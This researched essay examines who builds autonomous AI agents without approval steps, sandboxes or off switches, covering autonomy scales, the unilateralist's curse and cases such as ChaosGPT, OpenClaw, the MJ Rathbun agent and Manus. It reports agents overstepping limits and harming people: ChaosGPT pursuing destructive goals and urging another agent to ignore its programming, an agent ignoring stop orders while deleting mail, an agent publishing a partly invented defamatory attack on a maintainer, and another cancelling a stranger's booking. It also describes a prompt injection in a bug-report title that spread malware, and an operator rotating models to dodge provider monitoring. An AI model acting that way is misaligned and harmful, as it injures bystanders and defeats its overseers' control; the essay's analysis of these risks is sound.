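# Who would build unrestricted autonomous AI agents, and why

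## What an unrestricted agent is, and why it matters who builds one

An autonomous AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its actions and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each one. Most companies that sell such agents make them ask before spending money, decline some requests, work in a closed-off part of the computer and stop when the user tells them to. An unrestricted agent has no such limits. Those who might want one include hobbyists, startups, criminals and governments, as well as accelerationists, who believe on principle that AI development should go faster and with less restraint.

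Researchers disagree about when software becomes an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning software that makes its own plans in surroundings nobody can fully predict. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a sliding scale with four parts: how complex the goal is, how complex the surroundings are, how far the system plans and adapts by itself, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. In hacking, for example, a chatbot that suggests commands to a human intruder scores low on direct action, while a system that plans and carries out the whole intrusion from one instruction scores high on all four.

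### One turn of the loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. A second program, the scaffold, gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. According to Toner and colleagues, the scaffold is usually quite simple software that writes prompts for the model and converts the model's output into commands that other programs accept.

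When Google previewed an agent in May 2024, one example was returning a pair of shoes. In an errand like this, the scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model produces a next action, such as searching the mailbox for the receipt. The scaffold has the mail program run the search, adds the result, perhaps three emails, to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model. The model might then request the shop's return form, with the order number filled in. This cycle repeats until the errand is done or the agent gets stuck.

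Early agents often got stuck because errors compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step errand succeeds only 36% of the time. When Toner and colleagues asked an agent in 2024 to reserve a library book, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved a lot since then. At the time of that test, the gains were already coming mainly from better underlying models and less from cleverer scaffolds.

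The loop doesn't require a person. An approval step is a pause that a developer adds between the agent choosing an action and executing it, so leaving it out takes no skill.

### Levels of autonomy, and the limits on them

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grade systems by how much control the model has over what the program does.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
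|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own text | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system writes and runs | Nothing |

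The shoe-returning agent is a multi-step agent. It would become fully autonomous on this scale if it could write and run its own programs, because it would no longer be limited to the functions its developer listed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people grows with each level of autonomy, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They reach this conclusion by setting out benefits and risks for a list of values such as safety and privacy. They did not count accidents, so their analysis is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how much it rises. They also find that agents become more helpful as they become more autonomous, which is why people build more autonomous ones.

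"Fully autonomous" means different things on different scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who only watches. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, places the browser agents already on the market in the top two levels. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That claim fits a stricter definition, in which a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight or control.

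None of these scales measures how restricted an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists an emergency off switch as a requirement even at the observer level, so an agent can be highly autonomous and still restricted. An agent can also run without any restrictions while performing its tasks badly.

What would a cautious developer add? Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out ten principles drawn largely from what AI companies and regulators already do or recommend. Four of them do most of the restricting:

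- Least privilege: the agent gets only the access its current task needs, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that cuts it off from sensitive files and from most of the network.
- Human oversight: the agent pauses for approval before actions with high stakes or no way back.
- Interruptibility: a person can pause, redirect or stop the agent through a mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with, and can ideally undo what it did.
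- Runtime assurance: something other than the agent itself watches for behaviour that drifts from what its developer tested.

The remaining six concern traceable identity, audit logs, testing before release, resistance to attack, the stability of groups of agents, and whether people can follow an agent's reasoning. Developers also train the underlying model to refuse some requests, though Toner and colleagues judged in 2024 that such training could make bad behaviour rarer but not rule it out.

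These limits have drawbacks. Approval prompts slow the work down, and users who see too many of them begin to click through without reading. Developers are cautious to the degree that they give up capability, speed or revenue to keep the limits. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and only 9 had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Some agents may have undocumented controls, but mainstream commercial developers are not uniformly cautious.

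### Three things called "building an agent"

People use the phrase for three jobs that lie very far apart in cost.

The cheapest way to build an agent is to write a scaffold around somebody else's model. In 2023 small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI showed that a software wrapper could turn a chatbot into an agent, though not yet a useful one. Much of the industry now builds agents this way. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they surveyed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One programmer can write a scaffold, and many users can just download one, such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. The scaffold's author decides whether to include approval steps, logs, a sandbox and an off switch, but refusals are built into the model. If the model runs on its owner's servers, the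 owner can also monitor the traffic and close the account. The author benefits from new models without having to build them, since a scaffold written for last year's model usually becomes more capable as soon as its author connects it to this year's.

A builder who alters an open-weight model does not depend on the model's owner. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the release of weights as irreversible. Retraining takes more skill and computing power than building a scaffold, but only a small fraction of what the original training took. The retrained model no longer refuses requests, and it runs on a machine that no AI company supervises. It is usually less capable than the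 best closed models, because open-weight models trail them by some months.

A developer who trains a model from scratch controls everything about it, including what it learns and whether it refuses anything. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes data centres, specialist staff and more money than most companies or governments can raise. In the index, only frontier companies and Chinese developers ran agents on their own models. Training a small model is far cheaper but pointless for most purposes, since a better one is free to download.

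So news that someone has "built" a rogue agent means little unless we know which of these jobs they did. A very large number of people can build scaffolding, but only a handful of organisations can train a frontier model.

### Why one willing builder may be enough

If most developers are cautious, it is tempting to conclude that unrestricted agents will be rare and therefore unimportant. Simple probability points the other way. Suppose that n actors could each build a certain agent, and that each goes ahead with probability p, independently of the rest. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

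P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each able actor has a 1% chance of choosing to build an unrestricted agent, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 100 actors and 99% for 500. If persuasion halved each actor's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance among 500 actors would still be 92%. Reducing it to 10% would require an individual chance of about one in 4,700. When the individual chance is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of actors, so cutting the number of able actors tenfold reduces it about as much as making each actor ten times less likely to build one.

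The formula doesn't explain why anyone goes ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that a harmful initiative can go ahead without malice or selfishness. In their model, every actor wants the common good and estimates how much an initiative would serve it. Each estimate is the initiative's true value, V\*, plus a random error that isn't biased in either direction, and each actor proceeds if their estimate is above zero. A single estimate above zero is enough for a harmful initiative to go ahead, so the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. If V\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly proceeding. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

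One historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was another case in which perhaps one scientist in a hundred takes up work the other ninety-nine would leave alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors correct for the curse by pooling what they know, deferring to a law or a majority vote, or requiring a higher estimate of an initiative's value before they act. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should proceed only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only actors who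 take their own first judgement at face value. That is fair, but the correction works only if an actor recognises the situation and cares about the outcome, and a criminal group may do neither.

Another objection is that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, seems to reconcile the two sides best. He argues that societies already have institutions that catch most individual misjudgements. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new molecule does little harm, because the molecule must go through years of trials before it reaches patients.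 The curse matters where no such filter exists, and he gives rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as examples. He wrote that future AI would fall into all three categories.

Both calculations treat actors as independent, but builders copy one another. Imitation makes the first step less predictable and its consequences larger. If 100 actors all followed a single leader who had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance of any unrestricted agent would fall from 63% to 1%, but if the leader did go ahead, there would be 100 of them. Open-source software is closer to a mix of independence and imitation, in which whoever goes first makes the next attempt easier for everyone else. OpenClaw, for example, had many derivatives within months.

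The other omission concerns n, which should count only actors who can reach a dangerous capability level, the point at which an agent could cause mass harm or resist being stopped, given ordinary defences. Most people who would like to build such an agent cannot. If a thousand people are willing to try but only three actors have the means, n is three, and with p at 1% the chance that at least one of them proceeds is about 3%. "One is enough" is therefore a strong argument about scaffolds but a much weaker one about training frontier models. Enthusiasts are also over-represented among those who can act. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors lack a capability because they judged the project a bad idea and never prepared for it.

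### Four questions about any builder

Since n and p hide so much, it helps to assess four things about each actor separately. Capability is which of the three kinds of building the actor can manage, and with how strong a model. Incentive is what it gains from leaving the limits out, whether money, attention, military advantage or the satisfaction of acting on a conviction. Tolerance of risk to others is how much harm to strangers it will accept, which may differ between two firms with the same incentive. Deterrability is whether the prospect of punishment or failure could change its mind.

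Writing on malevolent actors and advanced AI uses a similar scheme with three factors: an actor's preferences, its willingness to act on them, and its resources. Resources closely match capability and can change the fastest, since a small group may acquire a rich backer or a leaked model overnight. The other two factors fit less well, because the scheme starts with preferences whose fulfilment would make catastrophe more likely, such as a wish for human extinction or for victory in a war. It does allow for less direct cases, including the pursuit of profit, but willingness still means readiness to use extreme methods. A hobbyist who switches off the approval prompts because they are tedious has no extreme end and uses no extreme method, so incentive and tolerance of risk describe that person better. None of the three factors covers deterrability, which can separate actors who otherwise look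 alike. A registered company and an anonymous criminal group may both run the same scaffold on the same model to make money, but only the company has an address where a court can send a summons.

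## Hobbyists: ChaosGPT and an OpenClaw agent that attacked a programmer

Hobbyists build agents in their spare time, usually by downloading a scaffold and connecting it to a model that a company charges for by the request. They are probably the largest group able to run an unrestricted agent, and most would gain little from one besides fun. In April 2023 one of them told an agent to destroy humanity, then posted the results on YouTube.

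### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold then only days old. Users gave AutoGPT a name, a character and some goals, usually for developing a business idea. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the anonymous person behind ChaosGPT chose the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people, and become immortal.

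By default, AutoGPT waited for its user to approve each action. ChaosGPT ran in "continuous mode", a setting that removed this approval step. It used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary developer API, and it could browse the web, read and save files, run code, and message other GPT agents.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Its written plan, which Futurism reproduced, had three steps: search for weapons, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into a long-term strategy. The plan had no step for obtaining a weapon. The program then output a statement that it first needed more power, which it would get by manipulating people within the law, starting on Twitter. So it posted there about how selfish and destructive human beings were, and about the Tsar Bomba.

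ChaosGPT also tried to hand some of the research to another agent running on GPT-3.5, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told the agent to ignore its programming, and when that didn't work, it went back to searching Google. When Futurism wrote about the project, ChaosGPT had produced only a combative Twitter account that followed no one but OpenAI.

ChaosGPT's plan failed without anyone having to intervene, because GPT-3.5 could not complete a long task and none of the available tools gave access to anything more dangerous than a search engine. Refusal training helped a little, since the agent that ChaosGPT tried to recruit refused. But whether GPT-3.5 refused seems to have depended on how the request reached it. The same model played the villain in the main loop without objecting, presumably because the character description there made the task look like a role.

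ChaosGPT is good evidence that some people will give an agent a terrible goal as a joke or a stunt. It is much weaker evidence of how many would do so if the agent might succeed. Someone who types "destroy humanity" into a program that can do little more than search the web is risking very little, and presumably knows it. Futurism still found the human motive more worrying than anything the program did. That worry has some merit, because a person who set an agent running for laughs has no particular reason to reconsider each time a better model comes out.

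### OpenClaw and the access people gave it

By late 2025 hobbyists could rent far better models. That November Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw as a hobby project. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, traced its names through the project's records. It started on 24 November as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and was then renamed CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* attributes the later name changes to a trademark dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

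OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Each message starts the usual loop between scaffold and model. Willison's copy could edit files, search the web, control a browser and run any command on the machine. Being able to run any command lets an agent write and run its own programs, which places OpenClaw at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' autonomy scale.

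OpenClaw can run tasks on a schedule, so it can start work without anyone messaging it. It keeps its memory and personality in plain text files, which the model reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. Owners can add abilities by installing "skills" from a public collection called ClawHub. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* counted more than 13,700 skills and noted that an agent can search for and install them without help.

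At the end of January 2026 OpenClaw had about 114,000 stars on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, and by 15 February it had 196,000. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. People were also buying hardware. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, bought a small Apple computer to experiment with such agents, and the shop assistant told him they were selling fast. He was wary of running OpenClaw itself and liked NanoClaw better, an imitation with a core of about 4,000 lines of code, short enough to read through. NanoClaw runs everything in closed-off containers by default, which shows that copying can spread restrictions as well as remove them.

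The oddest offshoot was Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans may only read. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had his own OpenClaw agent build it and said he hadn't written a line of the code. "How can we not give AI a place to hang out," he asked, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Within a week the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents and over 100,000 messages, and Meta has since bought it. Its users founded a lobster-themed religion, but many of them may not have been agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a great deal of plainly human activity posing as impressive machine behaviour. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, though it is fairly clear that many people found the idea entertaining.

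Steinberger said OpenClaw was not meant for non-technical users. Krebs on Security pointed out that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Many owners gave it that access. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of installations whose control pages were open to the internet. Anyone who found such a page could copy every password and key the agent used, read months of private messages, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. James Wilson, technology editor of a security news show, said he would not run such an agent without a virtual machine and an isolated network, but that a lot of people were just starting it up on their laptops.

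Some people got OpenClaw without asking for it. In January an attacker planted an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant. A Claude-based agent that Cline's developers used to sort incoming reports followed the instruction. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines.

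Expertise did not always help either. Summer Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. In February she asked her OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that the record outgrew what the model could take in, so the scaffold compressed the record and her instruction was lost. The agent started deleting mail in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop three times within about two minutes, but this had no effect, so she ran to the computer.

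Yue had asked for an approval step, but it existed only as a sentence in the record, which the scaffold could lose. A check in the scaffold's code that blocks deletions until the owner presses a button works regardless of what remains in the model's context. An off switch in the code has the same advantage, whereas Yue's orders to stop were just more text for the model to process.

OpenClaw is no longer a hobby project. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) describes the foundation's chief architect as courting large companies. Nvidia sells to the same market with NemoClaw, which adds security and sandboxing to OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that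 it simplified installation and changed the security features, among many other changes. The manual for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), covers user roles, password protection and writing an agent's rules as code.

These changes help owners who want limits. They may also bring in the people Steinberger had warned off, because the difficult installation used to keep many of them out. Owners who don't want limits can ignore the changes, since the licence lets anyone alter the program or keep running an old version.

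Dania Durnas, who writes for the security firm Aikido, argued that OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous, and that anyone who made it fully safe would have rebuilt ChatGPT. That seems too strong, because an agent that runs in a container or needs confirmation before deleting anything is somewhat less convenient but still mostly useful. But her argument explains why so many owners left the limits off.

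### The MJ Rathbun case

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent with a GitHub account in the name of MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down, and within about two hours the agent had published an attack on his character online. Shambaugh (2026) set out what he could establish about the agent in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

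Most details of the set-up come from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously some days later. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it schedule its own reminders to look for new projects and answer comments, and had it keep a public blog, which was easier to follow than a stream of messages. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to handle the reply itself, with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

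The operator was careful in other ways. The agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the real one, and had its own accounts, so the operator's personal data could not leak. This did not protect other people, because the agent could still damage a stranger's reputation with a blog and a GitHub account. The operator also switched between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Whatever the motive, this weakened a safeguard the operator did not control, the monitoring that a model's owner can do on its own servers.

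The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, opened by calling it a "scientific programming God". It also contained instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down before people or other AIs. The only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Some of this resembles the file that every new OpenClaw agent starts with, which contains instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and an invitation to rewrite the file over time. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the agent's file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually requires elaborate prompts to trick it, and he found none here.

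The code was trivial. It replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one in three places, which by the agent's own measurement cut the time for that step from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. He later explained that he had also left this task open as an exercise for beginners, whom the volunteers wanted to teach and keep. He had found the speed-up himself and could have written the code in less time than he spent describing it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever wrote it.

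The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider web, and published a post of about 1,100 words about him. The post presented him as a hypocrite who had made the same kind of improvement himself, and attributed the rejection to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent made up some of the details. It linked to the post under the closed submission, where his colleagues would see it. Another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), records the episode as a work log, listing the speed-up, the rejection as an "obstacle encountered", the "counterattack", and lessons including "Research is weaponizable".

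The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly in places where people had linked to its blog and not to his. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Shambaugh says an AI tool made them up. The site withdrew the article and apologised. Shambaugh expected most people to cope worse with such an attack than he did, because he knew how these agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the web.

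The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator says their only response to the complaints was to message it, "you should act more professional". The operator apologised in the statement but did not explain why the agent was left running, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also noted. Shambaugh guesses that the operator found the experiment too interesting to stop. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

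### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

As evidence that the agent acted alone, he points to its GitHub activity, which ran at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. The research and long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them and contained the kind of factual errors that language models make. The prose also reads like a model's, whereas the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. A troll would probably have attacked again, but this agent apologised and attacked nobody else.

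The operator may have directed the agent's attack. They are anonymous and published no logs, so nobody can check their statement, and they could have invented all of it, including the personality file. They could also have messaged the agent during those 59 hours. OpenClaw was at the height of its fame, so a spectacular incident would have brought attention, and six days is a long time to wait to explain an accident. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists.

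The attacker could have been a person posing as an agent. No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The 59 hours are strong evidence against an impostor, because a person has to sleep. They are much weaker evidence on whether the operator directed the attack or the agent acted alone, since an operator who typed one angry sentence to a running agent would have left the same pattern on GitHub. The direct evidence on that question is the operator's denial, the personality file, and a comment by the agent that guidance came only after the incident. All of it comes from the operator or from accounts the operator controlled. The agent's comment is also muddled, since it describes the agent as deploying itself. One line of the operator's statement even reads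 as an admission of having told the agent what to say, though the sentences around it suggest that a "not" was left out. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that getting one to do it on request would be trivial. Shambaugh's own estimate favours the agent acting alone by nearly four to one, but it rests largely on what a troll would have done differently, which is a reasonable argument but not a strong one.

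Even if the agent acted alone, someone or something wrote the combative lines in its personality file. The line about the programming god contains a mistake that looks human ("Your a"), while other lines read like a model's work. The operator claimed not to know when the instructions about free speech and not standing down got into the file, and said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote a few lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid much attention to the result.

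He also argues that it hardly matters which explanation is right, because in every case personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the victim, but the explanation matters a lot for understanding the people who run such agents, because it shows whether the operator meant to hurt somebody or just wasn't watching what the agent did.

### What hobbyists want

Curiosity is the motive hobbyists mention most often. duyet (2026), a programmer whose OpenClaw agent sent him reading material and maintained his home computers, wanted to see how much it could do and told it to build a company. It opened a group chat, made itself technical lead and brought in a second agent running on a different model. The two agents asked him for a GitHub account, which he gave them, and started on a website and a product while he mostly watched. Similar curiosity seems to have prompted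 the MJ Rathbun operator's "social experiment" and Automaton, a startup's commercial agent designed to earn its own money and copy itself.

Convenience probably accounts for more agents than curiosity does. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* praises OpenClaw for needing so little configuring, and other users had it fix code while they were away from their desks. Every approval step makes an agent less convenient. But an agent running an errand can affect people who never agreed to take part. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was trying to get its owner into a gym class. It had discovered that the booking site let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, and had tested this by removing the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third.

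Amusement and attention are harder to tell apart as motives. Whoever made ChaosGPT gave it a YouTube video and a Twitter account, which suggests they wanted an audience. Moltbook drew people who wanted to watch the bots and people who wanted to pass as bots. If Shambaugh is right about the six days, wanting attention can also lead someone to keep an agent running after something has gone wrong.

None of these motives requires ill will. In the two best-known cases, ChaosGPT had monstrous goals but hurt nobody, while MJ Rathbun, an agent meant to fix scientific software, published a defamatory attack on a stranger in 2026. Better models explain much of the difference, but so does supervision. ChaosGPT's owner was putting on a show and had every reason to watch the agent. MJ Rathbun's owner had set it up to run without needing to be watched, and the harm most likely came from that neglect.

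Neglect is also much more common than malice. Catastrophic goals are a worry because one person in a very large crowd might act on one, but the expected number of incidents from neglect is the number of agents multiplied by the rate at which unattended agents misbehave. If 100,000 people each ran an unattended agent, and one agent in 10,000 did something like this in a given month, there would be about ten such attacks a month that nobody intended. These figures are invented, but the number of agents is growing, and installing one keeps getting easier.

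## Startups competing on autonomy: Manus

A startup can sell millions of people an agent that saves them time by working unattended, while a hobbyist who runs one saves only their own time. In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, released a preview of Manus, a general-purpose agent that customers could give a task and leave to work on its own. Less than ten months later, Meta announced that it was buying the company.

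### The product and its buyers

Manus's chief scientist, Yichao "Peak" Ji, called it "a truly autonomous agent" in the launch video. According to Quartz, he said Manus delivered results without much prompting, while other agents were useful for generating ideas. The magazine Entrepreneur listed planning trips, researching a move abroad and analysing financial statements among its early uses.

*From Mind to Machine* (2025), an academic overview of Manus, describes how the system divides such a job among three sub-agents, which work inside a virtual computer in the cloud. One plans the steps, another carries them out with a browser, databases and code, and the third checks the results and can correct errors or send the work back for replanning. The third sub-agent does part of what a person would do at an approval step, but it acts after the step has been carried out, so it can fix a wrong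 figure in a presentation but can't unsend an email.

Butterfly Effect built Manus around another company's model. Within days of the launch, an outside developer used prompts to get into Manus's sandbox and concluded that the agent relied heavily on Claude. KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone’s debating* reports that Ji then confirmed it ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. It also used Browser Use, an open-source tool for operating websites. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* still described Manus as running on outside models. Butterfly Effect had mostly built a scaffold, and rivals could also pay to use Claude, so the company had to compete largely on how much of a job its scaffold could finish without help.

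Two million people joined Manus's waiting list within a week. By December 2025, eight months after launch, Manus claimed $100 million in annual recurring revenue with 105 employees. It said customers' tasks had used more than 80 million virtual computers and that it had brought about a move from question and answer to "true task delegation". Amazon's press release *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025) advertised "the world's first fully autonomous AI agent" along with its data security and compliance.

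These figures come from the company and its cloud supplier, and they don't show that people paid for Manus because of its autonomy. Cursor, a code editor in which programmers mostly worked alongside the model, was much bigger. Sacra's investment report *Manus at $90M/year* estimates that Cursor's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million at the end of 2024 to $500 million in May 2025. Customers will evidently pay for an agent they supervise closely if it is good enough at the work. Manus's revenue shows only that an agent sold as needing no supervision can also bring in a lot of money very quickly.

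Manus also attracted a buyer, Meta, which announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the price was more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's top planning agency prohibited the deal and ordered the companies to unwind it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributed the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

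The founders had moved the headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025. By the time of the order, employees were working in Meta's offices there and investors had received their money. According to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*, some investors were interested in a buyback because they had seen 2026 revenue projected at about $1 billion. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus announced on 1 September 2026 that it was independent again. Beijing had objected to a foreign owner, and its stated reasons did not concern the agent's autonomy.

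### Why asking less wins customers

Each approval request takes some of the user's time. The user also has to stay nearby, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times during a task, taking up $5 worth of the user's time, and that without those requests one task in 200 would go wrong in a way the user would have caught. If each of those errors cost the user $400 and other people $1,600, the average cost per task would be $2 to the user and $8 to other people.

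A user who switches to a rival agent that never asks for approval saves $5 and loses $2 on the average task, so switching makes sense for that user. But the total loss across everyone affected is $5, because the errors cost $10 and the approvals would have cost only $5. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the interruptions cost more than the user's share of the losses and less than the total losses.

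The rival also benefits because customers notice the lack of interruptions during their first task, whereas the errors are rare enough that someone who tries ten tasks before subscribing has a 95% chance of seeing none.

Much of the harm an agent does can fall on people other than its user, because agents act on things their users don't own. The OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list helped its owner, but the stranger lost their place. When an agent emails false information to a customer's clients or places a heavy load on a small website, much of the harm falls on the clients or the website's owner.

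A developer who would rather keep the approval steps must then either lose customers or make the steps optional. Anthropic makes them optional in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command, but according to Staufer and colleagues it also has an auto-approve mode that lets it take many steps without asking. The option shows that a comparatively cautious developer also sees demand for an agent that doesn't ask, though Anthropic may have just thought that experienced programmers should decide for themselves.

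The calculation overstates the protection lost by removing prompts that users click through unread. In the example, if users caught only a third of those errors, the approvals would prevent about $3.30 of losses at a cost of $5, and dropping them would be right for everybody. The argument is therefore strongest for rare, serious actions that a person would stop to read about, and weak for routine ones.

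### What pushes the other way

Customers avoid products that hurt them. If the error in the example cost more than $1,000 instead of $400, the user would do better with the agent that asks. This may be why developers of browser agents, which mostly run without interruption, tend to keep approval steps for logins and payments, where a mistake costs the customer money.

Losing data can also quickly drive customers away, and Manus acted as if it knew this. In August 2026 it had to delete some users' data to meet regulators' requirements for its separation from Meta. Manus' *A note to our users* explained that the deletion covered data generated since the acquisition and was not caused by a security breach. The company warned the affected users, let them back up their data and set no deadline for restoring it. There are no figures on how many of them left.

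Large companies can demand controls before they sign a contract. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when a business sets up one of its Breeze agents. Business agents also tend to have a narrower range of actions. But buyers also want automation, and a Breeze agent triggered by a change to a database record can run without approval. Large buyers seem to demand proof of data security most consistently. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only 5 had no documented compliance standard, such as a security certificate, while 10 had no documented AI safety framework.

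Insurers and courts could make developers pay for harm to strangers. In the example, a liable developer would have to charge customers another $8 per task, and the agent that never asks would no longer be the better buy. Some of those affected have started to push back. Amazon took legal action against Perplexity after complaining that the company's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. The person bumped down a gym's waiting list does not have the legal resources to apply that kind of pressure.

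### Thirty agents compared

Manus is a single, spectacular example, so it may not be typical. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each could carry out general tasks with little oversight, could be used without programming skill, and had either many users or an important developer. The index records 45 fields of information about each agent, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the companies.

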